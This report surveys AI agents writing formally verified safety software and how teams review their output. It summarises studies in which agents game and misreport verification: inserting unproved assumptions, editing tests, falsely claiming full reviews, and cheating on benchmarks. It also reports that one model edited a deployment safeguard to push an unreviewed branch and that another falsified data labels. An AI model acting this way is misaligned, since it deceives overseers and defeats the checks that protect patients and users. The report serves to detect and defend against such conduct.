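Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, describes a collection of security software that agents wrote in SPARK at secunet, a German security company. It includes encryption methods, some designed to withstand quantum computers, and programs for the network protocols TLS (secure web connections), IKEv2 (private network setup), SSH (remote logins) and Matrix (chat messages). The IKEv2, SSH and Matrix programs are prototypes.

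| Software | Lines of code | Proof obligations | Strongest property proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic library | 33,100 | 34,820 | Functional correctness for hash functions, AES and X25519; no run-time errors in the rest |
| Certificate authority | 17,300 | 2,696 | Functional correctness for reading messages and certificates; no run-time errors in the signature code |
| TLS and Matrix client | 15,000 | 3,496 | No run-time errors |
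| IKEv2 | 6,700 | 2,039 | No run-time errors |
| SSH | 3,800 | 1,190 | No run-time errors |
| Hash map | 1,800 | 5,039 | Functional correctness |
| Total | 77,700 | 49,280 | |

The agents account for about 75,900 lines and 44,200 proof obligations, excluding the hash map and its contracts, which people wrote. The proofs of functional correctness compare the code with a mathematical model and cover the parts whose mathematics is simple enough to model. All the quantum-resistant methods have only the weaker proof, and no protocol has a security proof.

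The agent wrote tests, contracts, code and loop invariants, then ran the tests and GNATprove. It sorted each unproved obligation by its likely cause, such as a real bug, a missing contract or a limit of the prover, and tried simple repairs before giving the solvers more time. It worked from a file of instructions on SPARK, which it updated after each project. The team switched from GPT-5.5 to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through, mainly to save money, and noticed no change in quality. This gives some support to the claim that who or what writes the code matters less when a prover checks it.

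A human supervisor chose between alternatives and reviewed the work but wrote no code, contracts or proofs. Two encryption methods and the SSH program took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model costs. One of the methods, FrodoKEM, took six of those hours, compared with about six weeks for a junior SPARK developer on a similar program. Philipp estimates a 20- to 40-fold saving. That estimate rests on this one comparison, which involved proving only run-time safety, so it is not a sound basis for planning proofs of functional correctness.

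Two defects survived complete proofs. FrodoKEM comes in several sizes, and the agent's code packed two bits into each number for all of them, which is right only for the smallest. Official test data for the larger sizes exposed the mistake. In the agent's SSH program, the code swapped two fields when calculating the encryption keys. When the program connected to OpenSSH, the standard implementation, the connection appeared to start normally, but the first encrypted message failed. If the agent had written both ends of the connection, both would have computed the same wrong keys.

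In both cases the contracts did not state the relevant property, so no proof obligation covered it. A new safety function usually has no official test data or second implementation to expose such mistakes.

The agent also evaded the prover. In its first version of ML-KEM, another encryption method, it could not prove some obligations. It inserted `pragma Assume`, a statement that GNATprove accepts without proof, and reported success. Philipp's team found this in review and added a rule against it. The agent then used the setting `SPARK_Mode => Off` to exclude code from proof in many places. The team couldn't ban that setting because some code, such as network access, has to stay outside the proof.

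### Robot controllers and GNAT Foundry

Few safety-critical projects use SPARK, and many engineers cannot write formal specifications. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding*, by Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), describes a method intended to require neither. A language model writes a controller in Java. Conventional programs then extract mathematical models from the code and pass them to three verification tools. Dafny checks individual functions, FDR4 checks the behaviour of the whole controller, and Isabelle checks for states in which the controller gets stuck. Each failed check produces a correction request to the language model.

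The researchers tried this on three published designs:

| Controller | Requirements | Lines of Java |
|---|---|---|
| Small ground robot | 23 | About 220 |
| Safety controller for an underwater vehicle | 51 | 613 |
| Robot that searches for a chemical leak | 81 | 618 |

All 15 runs, five for each design, ended with code that passed every check, while none of the 30 single attempts without feedback did. When the model received only compiler errors, every run still failed the formal checks. Success therefore depended on the provers' messages, not just on the extra attempts.

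These are closer to safety functions than encryption is, but they are small, and the researchers first had to write detailed requirements for each. The developer never has to read the formal models, which makes the method easier to use but means the developer may not notice if a model fails to express the requirement. Wei and colleagues call their result a step toward certification.

AdaCore makes a stronger claim for GNAT Foundry, one of its SPARK products. *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software*, a company blog post dated November 2026, describes it as combining AI code generation, SPARK proof and support for requirements, and claims that it "proves every line". Every line of `Hour_Total` is also proved, but the function would still pass the proof if it returned zero. A buyer should ask which properties the product proves and who approves the contracts.

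AdaCore's other accounts report mixed results. Its *Content by M. Anthony Aiello* advertises encryption code that AI wrote and proved functionally correct with no human guidance, starting from formal specifications published by the US National Security Agency. In another experiment, an AdaCore engineer had an agent translate part of an existing C++ system for unmanned vehicles into SPARK. The translation worked, but he says the automatic proof got "not very far". That system had no thorough requirements. An agent could plausibly prove much more when it starts from an exact specification, though the two tests may also have used different models.

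*Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, an article by an AdaCore executive in Embedded Computing Design, describes using an agent to repair old SPARK proofs. Running the prover, rather than the model, took most of the time. Philipp also reports that a full proof run takes hours. A team that wants to prove every change will have to plan for this wait, perhaps by proving only the affected functions during the day and everything overnight.

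### Success rates on benchmarks

*AxDafny* (2026) distinguishes writing a program from writing its proof, meaning the invariants and other statements that the prover needs. Benchmark figures often mix these two tasks. A third task, writing the contracts, matters most in a safety project.

| Benchmark | What the model writes | Best result reported |
|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Proof steps for Dafny programs | 86%, Claude Sonnet 3.5 with extra tools |
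| VeruSAGE-Bench | Proofs for Rust system software | 94%, Claude Opus 4.5 |
| VeruSAGE-Bench, no helper lemmas | The same, without ready-made intermediate results | 87%, Claude Opus 4.5 |
| DafnyComp | Contracts for two to five connected functions | 2% within eight attempts |

The tools in *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) added 16 percentage points to what the model achieved alone. One tool compares the program before and after each attempt, and rejects any attempt that changes the program's logic to make the proof easier. A safety project needs the same check on changes to its contracts.

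*VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) draws 849 tasks from nine projects, so its programs are more realistic. Progress on it was fast. In the same setting, o4-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, proved 17% of the tasks and Opus 4.5 proved 94%. The harder tasks cost $52 each on average, or nearly $24,000 for all 460, and about 60 of them remained unproved. All the models in the table have successors, so current agents probably do better.

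Models used to do much worse when they had to write the code, the specification and the proof together. *VerifyThisBench* (2025) tested models on this combined task and reported that even the best models of the time generally performed poorly.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) report the 2% figure in *Local Success Does Not Compose*. They took Dafny programs made of several functions, removed the contracts and had models rewrite them. Models that passed more than 58% of single-function tests almost never wrote contracts that the prover accepted for the whole program. In the first version of the study, from 2025, Xu and colleagues traced 39.2% of the failures to fragile specifications. Typically, one function's postcondition was slightly too weak to establish the next one's precondition, so the proof failed along the whole chain. `Hour_Total` and `Allowed_Dose` fail to combine for the same reason.

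There is still little evidence on whether agents can prove functional correctness across a large program or only for isolated functions. Xu and colleagues built their programs by joining unrelated contest problems, which may fit together less naturally than the parts of a designed system. Their headline figure also counts separate attempts, while an agent in practice reads each error message and tries again. Philipp's agents wrote contracts for tens of thousands of lines of code that did fit together, but most of those contracts only had to rule out run-time errors, which takes far less detail than describing what each function computes.

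A team can reduce the problem by having engineers write the contracts between major parts before agents fill in the rest. The engineers then find a mismatch when they compare two contracts, rather than after weeks of proof work on each side.

### Proofs that cover less than they appear to

The quickest way to get GNATprove to accept the two pump functions together is to insert `pragma Assume (Hour_Total (Doses) <= Limit);` before the call. But if the patient had already received 12,000 microlitres, the function would still calculate −2,000, and the pump would either stop with an error or continue with a meaningless number, depending on how the team compiled the program.

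A false assumption can do even more damage if it contradicts the code. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the prover may accept every later statement in the function, including false ones.

*Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) demonstrates this and related problems in Hax, a tool used to verify encryption software. Hax translates a program from Rust into F*, a language with a prover. The proof covers the translation, so it holds for the original program only if the two behave the same way. Kobeissi found three kinds of gap: the translation can change the program's meaning, the tool's library can leave out what a basic operation computes, and a developer can add assumptions without proving them.

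He wrote five short encryption programs, each with a security gap that the usual functional tests miss. The prover fully accepted three of them, according to *The Verification Facade* (2026), a summary by his company, Symbolic Software. The other two failed because of an unrelated limit in the tool, and projects often accept such code without full proof. One of the accepted programs sets a bit that it should clear, then assumes that the bit is clear. In another, the verified model stops when a number grows too large, but the released program lets the number wrap round and carries on, as in the pump's faulty bubble calculation.

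Kobeissi designed these programs to expose the gaps. Agents didn't write them, and they don't show how often such faults occur by accident. He confirms that Hax gives genuine proofs for simple functions with bounded loops. His evidence of real mistakes comes from earlier work on verified encryption libraries, published as *Verification Theatre*. Symbolic Software counts 16 vulnerabilities in that work, across six projects, whose causes include wrong specifications and false assumptions. People made those mistakes, and agents that write contracts and assumptions much faster could make more of them.

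The extraction step used by Wei and colleagues carries the same risk, because their provers check models of the Java code rather than the code itself. SPARK reduces this risk by putting contracts in the source code and analysing that code directly, although GNATprove still translates the program internally.

Assumptions are easy to find because each has a fixed keyword. A project could keep a list of approved assumptions and excluded code, and have the build reject any that aren't listed. This would allow the legitimate exceptions that kept Philipp from imposing a ban. NVIDIA's *Terminology*, part of the company's published process for SPARK, pairs each suppressed tool message with a written justification. An engineer has to approve the justification, as with a deviation from a coding rule.

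Weak contracts are harder to find, because no keyword marks them. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who head the verification company Proofcraft, warn that AI-written specifications can give developers a false sense of security, Inc. Russia reports. For the pump, an engineer should at least write or approve the contract of every function that can harm the patient. The agent can write the invariants and other proof steps freely, since a wrong one only makes the proof fail.

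### Timing, hardware and the compiler

A proof of `Allowed_Dose` does not limit how long the function takes. Similarly, a contract for AIR-1 can require the software to call `motor_stop`, but a pump that stops ten seconds too late has still failed. Philipp had this problem with encryption, where small differences in timing can reveal a key. His team measured the timing with two separate tools, and the agent had to pass this check. A safety project can check a limit on execution time the same way, as long as it measures on the real processor.

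Proof also cannot show that the air detector works, that the wiring is sound or that the motor responds correctly to commands. Contracts describe what the software should do if its inputs have certain properties, but a broken sensor can supply inputs that have those properties and are still wrong.

The proof also assumes that the compiler is correct. GNATprove analyses source code, but the pump runs machine code, and a compiler fault could change its behaviour. DeepMind's Signal project avoided this assumption by checking the compiled program. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that agents wrote 1.2 million lines of specifications and reasoning about the encryption, then 5.3 million lines of proof to check the machine instructions. They flagged 1% of the code for people to review.

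The project took four weeks, and Google has not disclosed its cost. It covered only parts of Signal and benefited from earlier verification work by the Signal Foundation. The result shows that proof down to machine code is becoming possible for a well-resourced team, but few safety projects could copy it today.

Tests therefore remain useful after a proof. According to Inc. Russia, the head of the testing company Antithesis says his firm spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found more defects with its own tests. SPARK lets a team compile the contracts into the test version of the program. If a proved contract fails during a test on the real hardware, an assumption, the compiler or the hardware is at fault.

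### What DO-333 gives credit for

DO-333, published in Europe as ED-216, is the formal methods supplement to DO-178C. It allows an applicant to meet some of the objectives through formal analysis instead of reviews and tests. The notation must have an exact mathematical meaning, and the method must be sound. The applicant must also state and justify every assumption, including any introduced with `pragma Assume`.

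If `Allowed_Dose` were part of an aircraft system, the credit would work out roughly as follows:

| What the project has to show | What a SPARK proof can contribute | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The code meets its low-level requirement | It can replace a review and many tests, if the contract states the whole requirement | Review of the contract and of each assumption |
| The low-level requirement agrees with DOSE-1 | Very little, because DOSE-1 is ordinary English | An engineer's review |
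| The requirements are complete and no code lacks a purpose | Part of the evidence | Further analysis, because tests no longer supply all the coverage data |
| The compiled program has the proved properties | Nothing by itself | Evidence about the compiler's output, or tests of the compiled program |
| The software works on the real hardware | Nothing | Tests on that hardware |

An assessor should take the exact objectives from the supplement. The prover will normally need tool qualification, but the agent that wrote the proof steps does not. No tool checks whether an agent's contract matches the requirement, so contracts need a full human review, by an independent reviewer where the level requires one.

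There seems to be no published case of a project earning DO-333 credit for proofs written by an agent. The first applicants will probably find it easiest to start with small functions that have exact requirements, such as a dose limit, and to keep their usual tests until the authority accepts the proofs.

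## Detecting skipped or misreported verification

A test run or proof counts as evidence only if the tool ran on the code that the project will ship. An agent can spoil that evidence by skipping a required step, changing a test to fit the code, disabling a check or reporting work it didn't do. The record is then wrong, so an assessor who relies on it has no reason to look further. This differs from a weak contract or a mistake shared by code and tests, where the check ran and the record is true. The evidence that agents skip or misreport verification comes from ordinary software and artificial tests, not from projects under a safety standard.

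### Forgetting, misunderstanding and pursuing the score

Suppose the pump agent finishes a change without running the static analyser. It may have forgotten, meaning that it followed the rule earlier and then stopped. It may have misunderstood, for instance by taking "run the checks" to mean only the tests. Or it may have aimed for whatever marks the task as finished, such as a passing test run, even though the instructions made clear that the engineer wanted something else.

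| Cause | Typical trace in the records | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Earlier changes have an analyser run and this one has none | The server runs the analyser on every change |
| Misunderstanding | The agent ran something narrower and described it openly | A rule with the exact command and scope |
| Pursuing the score | A test or a setting changed soon after a failure | Tests that the agent cannot edit, and an accepted way to stop |

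A single incident rarely shows why an agent skipped or misreported a check. The team can repeat the task with one change, such as a reminder or a more exact rule, and see whether the agent complies. In the test of AI contribution rules, one message led agents to correct nearly every skipped check, so a reminder is probably enough for many omissions. A reminder is unlikely to help an agent that has the rule in its context and can't finish the task without breaking it.

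### False claims in real work reports

In everyday use, coding agents often make false or unsupported claims about their work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 agent reports with records of what the agents had done. The reports came from randomly chosen sessions in which developers worked with agents on public repositories, and 162 of them (37.2%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim.

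They also classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Only 21 misreported the result of a check. In 69.3%, the agent overstated what its work had achieved, often after real edits and passing tests. One agent passed 225 tests, sent its change to the wrong branch and reported "Done". Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had examined the previous version. A third cut a checking tool's output down to the number of files checked and reported "All clean". That number showed only that the tool had run, and a later check found a formatting error.

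These sessions resemble supervised project work more closely than any others here, because real developers set the tasks and read the replies. But the developers had volunteered to publish their logs, and the researchers did not study companies with formal review. The count of 339 claims also excludes every false claim that no user noticed.

Agents' claims of completion deserve the most suspicion. *AgentSWE* (2026), which had agents build or improve other agents, compared the agents' final reports with their recorded actions. Nine reports conflicted with the records, and in all nine the agent claimed to have completed the task. None of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure conflicted with the records. In four of the nine, the agent vouched for code it had never run in its final form. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol delivered a file that differed from every version it had run.

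### Reviews that skip files

A false report of a review is especially harmful in a safety project because a review leaves little other evidence to inspect. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models five review tasks, including a security audit and a decision on whether a payments service was ready for release. They asked each agent in the prompt to explain how it had scoped its review. All the files fitted into every model's context, so no model had to skip files for lack of space.

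The researchers counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to that file. Even so, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The last three columns of the table break down those incomplete runs.

| Model | Saw part of every file | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.0% | 41.0% | 0% | 59.0% |
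| Claude Fable 5 | 47.0% | 24.5% | 1.9% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 5.1% | 37.3% | 57.6% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18.0% | 24.4% | 65.9% | 9.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40.0% | 35.0% | 13.3% | 51.7% |
| All 12 models | 32.1% | 19.6% | 27.5% | 52.8% |

The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, while agents that had seen every file missed 32.4%. Requiring an agent to share the work among subagents (helper agents it starts) increased the number of complete reviews, but in 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete, the agent did not disclose the gap.

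Forgetting is a poor explanation for these results, because the list of files the agent had opened was still in its context. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training is the cause, though they did not test this. If the people or programs that grade an agent's work see only a convincing summary, they may reward the agent for appearing to finish.

The tasks resemble a company's review work, but the researchers made them demanding, with evidence spread over many files, and nobody supervised the agents, so the rates overestimate what a team would see in small reviews. For a review of a large module, a team should have the harness list the files and lines the agent actually opened.

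### Tests that contradict the specification

Agents can also make false reports because they forget or misunderstand instructions, so researchers need a special design to isolate cases where an agent is pursuing a score. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests of existing programming tasks so that no correct program could pass. In one task, the specification implied the answer 2, but the altered test required 3. The researchers told the agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the two conflicted. Any agent that passed had therefore broken its instructions.

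GPT-5 passed 76% of 349 tasks from real repositories when one expected value in the tests was wrong, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of short single-file problems with one wrong value. Claude models mostly passed by editing the tests, while OpenAI's models used more varied methods, including writing code to satisfy a particular test instead of the requirement.

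The researchers then varied the set-up to see what reduced cheating:

| Change | Effect | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Strict instruction to stop at a conflict | GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1% on short problems | On repository tasks, it fell only from 66% to 54% |
| Read-only tests | Agents could no longer edit the tests | They could still fit their code to the tests |
| Hidden tests | Cheating fell to nearly zero | Agents solved fewer of the original, possible tasks |
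| An option to stop and call a person | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9%, and o3 from 49% to 12% | The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller |

These models are now old, but newer ones still cheat on impossible coding problems. *Section 4a*, a set of online notes on Anthropic's system card (a developer's own report on a model's tests and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5% of these problems, or 20.0% with a prompt against cheating. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% and 37.5%, respectively. Anthropic's problems may differ from those in *ImpossibleBench*, so the two sets of figures don't show a trend.

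Agents seem to tamper with tests much less often when the task is possible. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes an experiment in which four agents worked on a task that called for new tests, so test files changed, as expected, in 445 of 504 steps. The author found no step where an agent had marked a test to be skipped, and none where the agent's code passed its own tests but failed the original ones. Agents that don't tamper with tests may still misreport their work, however, as the author also confirmed 13 cases in which an agent had claimed too much in its closing message.

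Engineers on a safety project can accidentally give an agent an impossible task if they change a requirement but leave an old test in place. The agent may then be right that the test is wrong, but it still should not resolve the conflict by editing the test, because the same edit would hide a real fault if the code were wrong instead.

### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating can also make measurements of an agent almost meaningless. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In some cases, the model obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers.

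| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A few long tasks can change the estimate greatly. Excluding the attempts removed all the data for several long tasks, which is why that interval extends beyond five working years. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

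The setting differs from supervised work because an automatic scorer judged each attempt and no engineer read the changes. METR also notes that prompt wording can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says this did not alter its conclusions. A team that tests an agent by counting passed tests faces the same problem on a smaller scale, and should decide before the trial how to score a pass obtained by forbidden means.

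### System cards and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers publish some figures, but these seldom isolate false reports of verification. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation based on 54,218 past tasks from the company's internal use of Codex. A monitoring model raised low-severity flags, which cover overclaimed success among other things, on 19.46% of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and 13.62% with GPT-6 Astra. Flags for serious misbehaviour fell from 73 to 34.

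The tasks came from professional work, which makes the comparison more relevant than one based on puzzles. But another model simulated the tools' responses, no engineer was present, and Astra's recorded reasoning more often showed awareness that it might be in a test (9.6% of tasks against 2.8%). Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use.

One of the serious flags is directly relevant to a safety project. A user asked Astra to deploy emergency changes from an unreviewed branch. The deployment script had a safeguard that permitted only the main branch, but it failed because Astra could edit the script. Astra added an exception and tried to deploy.

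The card also reports tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. In a simulated research task, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. When the evaluators asked follow-up questions, the model sometimes repeated its false claims, so asking an agent whether its report is true is a weak check.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in the company's own tests, and had sometimes given an inaccurate account of its actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company shelved the release because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope and fell short in how it told users about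 its work.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that the model had become better at finishing tasks instead of stopping short. This trade-off is plausible because an agent trained to push through obstacles may treat a failing check as another obstacle. All this coverage relies on one Wall Street Journal article. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but that the Wall Street Journal did not name them. Without rates or test designs, nobody outside OpenAI can estimate how the model would have behaved in a supervised project. The case still shows that a newer model can report its work less accurately than the one it replaces, so a team should repeat its own checks after every model change.

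### A procedure for trustworthy records

A project can protect its evidence without knowing why an agent misreports:

1. A build server that the agent cannot control runs every required check on the exact version proposed for merging.
2. Someone other than the agent approves any change to existing tests, analyser settings and the list of required checks.
3. The server stores the complete output of each tool.
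4. A script, and then a person, compares the agent's report with the stored output.
5. An engineer repeats a random sample of the checks.

The agent can still run the tests and the analyser while it works, but those runs don't count as evidence. Its login must not let it change the server's scripts or stored results. Otherwise, it could add an exception, as Astra did.

The server can accept new test files but require approval to edit, delete or skip an existing one. Blocking every change to the test directory would stop the agent from adding tests, which is often part of its job. New tests still need to be reviewed against the requirement. Keeping a few tests hidden from the agent also helps, because it can't fit its code to a test it doesn't know about. When one of these tests fails, an engineer can tell the agent which requirement the code violates without showing it the test.

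Each stored result should include the code version, the command, the tool's version and settings, the time, and the number of tests that passed, failed and did not run. The output must come straight from the tool. After the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, METR found clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, according to Smyth and colleagues. The attack arose from a cyber evaluation that went wrong, which is very far from ordinary project work, but it shows that an agent's transcript isn't always a reliable record of what the agent ran.

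Yang and colleagues suggest three questions for the comparison: which outcome and conditions the work has established, what the full check result shows, and whether the evidence belongs to the named version. A script can compare versions and test counts, but a reader has to judge whether a passing test supports the claim.

A language model can help find suspicious claims. A detector that the same researchers built on GPT-6 Astra flagged 87% of the unfaithful claims in their sample, and 91% of its flags were correct. When simply asked to look for such claims, the model found 60%. Both results depend on the researchers' own labels. On the repository tasks in *ImpossibleBench*, older models monitoring other agents detected only 42% to 65% of the cheating. Some accepted plausible excuses, such as a need to stay compatible with older versions. A model's approval therefore cannot replace the comparison.

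Repeating a random sample of checks matters most for those the server can't run alone, such as timing measurements on a real pump or a review by an agent. If 5% of the records are wrong, a random sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one wrong record, and a sample of 59 has a 95% chance.

### A pump change that passes "all tests"

Suppose nurses complain that the pump stops too often because a single stray reading triggers the air alarm. The team approves a new version of AIR-1: *the software shall stop the pump motor when the air detector reports a bubble above the volume limit in two readings in a row, or reports a detector fault in any one reading.* An engineer updates the tests, and an agent changes `air_check`. The agent reports, "The air alarm now needs two consecutive readings. All tests pass."

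The build server runs the 12 tests for AIR-1 and stores this output, shortened here:

```
version 8f3c21a
test_AIR_1_one_reading_over_limit    passed
test_AIR_1_two_readings_over_limit   passed
test_AIR_1_single_fault              SKIPPED: simulator not found
(nine more tests, all passed)
11 passed, 0 failed, 1 skipped
status: success
```

The test was skipped because somebody unplugged the device that imitates the detector. The test program, like many others, does not treat a skipped test as a failure, so the server marks the change as successful.

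| Record | What it shows | Does it expose the omission? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's report | "All tests pass" | No |
| Server's status | Success | No |
| List of changed files | Only `air_check` changed | No, but it rules out an edited test |
| Version in the log | The same version as the one proposed for merging | No, but it rules out an outdated result |
| Full test output, compared with the list of required tests | 12 tests required, 11 run | Yes |

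An engineer plugs in the simulator and reruns the tests on the same version, and the single-fault test fails. The agent had applied the two-reading rule to detector faults as well as bubbles, so the pump would keep running after the first fault report.

The agent's session record shows that its own test run produced the same line about the missing simulator. The agent may have taken "all tests" to mean all the tests that ran, or it may have left out a detail that would have kept it from finishing. The team can't tell which from one case. They add a rule that every report must list the required tests that did not run, and they set the server to reject a change if any required test is skipped. They also keep the first log alongside the later passing one, so that an assessor can see what went wrong and how the team found it.

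## Organising human review and steering

Most of the checks described so far need an engineer to read something and make a decision. For example, somebody has to approve the contract for the dose limit, judge a deviation request, or notice that only 11 of 12 tests ran. An agent can produce material much faster than people can read it, so a project has to plan who reviews what, when they review it, and how much the agent may produce in a week.

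### Decisions that stay with people

People have to approve the requirements, because every later check assumes they are correct. People also have to judge deviations from the standards. Whoever approves a deviation has to be accountable for the decision and know the hardware well enough to question the stated reason.

Independence is harder to judge when an engineer steers an agent through a change. The engineer shapes the result with prompts and corrections, and may come to share the agent's reading of the requirement. DO-178C doesn't say whether that engineer counts as the author. A cautious project will assume so and give the review to a colleague. If every engineer on the team steers an agent, they can review one another's changes.

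People also have to decide when to stop an agent, since it may not stop itself. *SWE-chat* (2026), an analysis of real users' sessions with coding agents, reports that agents rarely signal uncertainty and that users usually find errors only by inspecting the output. A team should therefore set stopping conditions before the work starts. On the pump project, the harness could halt the agent after three failed attempts at the same test, or when it tries to edit a file outside its task. An engineer then corrects the instructions, takes over or discards the work. Discarding 2,000 lines is less wasteful than it may seem, because they took little effort to produce and would take more than a day to review properly.

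### Approving steps, gates or exceptions

A project can arrange human review in three ways. With step-by-step approval, the harness pauses before every edit or command until a person approves it. With fixed gates, the agent works freely within a stage, and a person reviews the result before the next stage begins. With review by exception, automatic checks let most changes through, and a person sees only those that a check or an agent flags.

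| Arrangement | Cost | What it tends to miss | Where it could suit (DO-178C levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each step | Highest, because an engineer has to stay with the agent | Problems that appear only in the finished change | Actions that are hard to undo, at any level, in addition to gates |
| Review at fixed gates | Moderate, but grows with the agent's output | Wrong turns between gates, and details in large changes | Levels A to D |
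| Review of exceptions only | Lowest | Anything that no check or agent flags | Level E, prototypes and internal tools |

The last column is a judgement, because DO-178C does not assign these arrangements to levels and no published trial seems to compare all three on the same work.

Having an engineer approve every step uses their attention poorly, even though it looks like the strictest arrangement. If a feature takes 300 steps and the engineer spends 20 seconds on each, the approvals take 100 minutes. The engineer will have seen the work only in fragments and must still review the finished change.

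Reviewers can also start approving steps out of habit. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. In one randomised experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra effort. They were labelling data rather than reviewing code, but rejecting an agent's step also takes more effort than approving it. Step approval is still worthwhile for a few actions, such as loading new software onto a pump or changing the release script.

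Fixed gates fit safety standards best, because a project under DO-178C already defines conditions for entering each stage. For AIR-1, an engineer could approve the requirement and a table of expected results before the agent writes code. A colleague would review the code and tests before the merge, and someone would check the records before release. Gates should be close together, so that a misunderstanding affects a few hundred lines of code instead of several thousand.

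In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 wanted check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. Their most common worry, shared by 13, was subtle bugs that pass review. The sample is small, and users' preferences don't show which schedule for check-ins catches the most errors.

Engineers who review only exceptions will miss problems that nothing flags. The pump's build server reported success although it had skipped a test, so no exception would have reached an engineer. The Bun port came fairly close to review by exception, with one supervising engineer and agents reviewing each change, but it had a very large test suite. Toyota's MISRA Copilot instead requires an engineer to accept every fix.

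### The AUMOVIO pilot

Amazon Web Services and AUMOVIO ran a rare trial on production automotive code. Zinovyeva and colleagues gave an assistant to nine volunteer developers at AUMOVIO, who used it for two weeks on their own tasks in active C and C++ projects and then answered a survey.

The assistant had three tools. "Generate" writes a function from its signature, documentation and linked requirements, "edit" changes existing code, and "verify" checks code against the company's simplified rule sets. The agent could run all three, and developers could also run "verify" directly on any code. Zinovyeva and colleagues wanted this because a model is poorly suited to judge whether code it wrote needs scrutiny.

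"Verify" was the most-used tool, with four of ten selections, compared with three for each of the other two. Developers could choose more than one. The researchers see its use as a sign that developers treat checking as a separate step. Developers also ran it on code that people had written, so it was useful even when they had no new function to generate. The survey doesn't establish why "Verify" came first, and its one-vote lead is too small to need explaining.

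Six of the eight developers who answered the question (the reported 75%) preferred the faster configuration, a general model that received the automotive rules in its prompt, to a model that AWS had trained further on AUMOVIO's code. Hosted models in the preferred configuration answered in about 15 to 29 seconds, while the specially trained models took 85 to 94. The researchers think speed mattered because developers were repeatedly reading, editing and checking code. But the two configurations also used different models, so the pilot can't separate the effect of speed from that of other differences.

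Developers remained cautious about the output. One said it always conformed to the rules, five said most of the time, two said sometimes and one said never. Four used the assistant daily and four used it rarely. These answers are self-reported, and the researchers did not record how much generated code the developers committed or how heavily they edited it first. The pilot is evidence that some automotive developers will run a check they control. It provides no evidence about defects, and a developer who runs "verify" on their own change still needs an independent reviewer.

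### When output doubled at a software company

A much larger study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), shows what can happen to review when agents increase output. It followed 802 developers at a customer-support software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests (changes submitted for review) merged per engineer within a year.

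By April 2026, the average active developer at the company studied submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the figure for early 2025. AI probably didn't cause all of the increase, because developers chose when to adopt it. The main estimate, which accounts for company-wide changes, is a 1.46-fold gain. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled.

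| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Reviewed automatically by AI | About 19% | About 84% |

On these figures, the number of pull requests that received a written comment from a person rose by about two-thirds, because there were so many more pull requests overall. But the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment doubled.

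Some of those silent approvals may have followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong, but a safety assessor couldn't tell them from approvals by someone who never opened the file. A safety project should therefore require reviewers to record what they checked.

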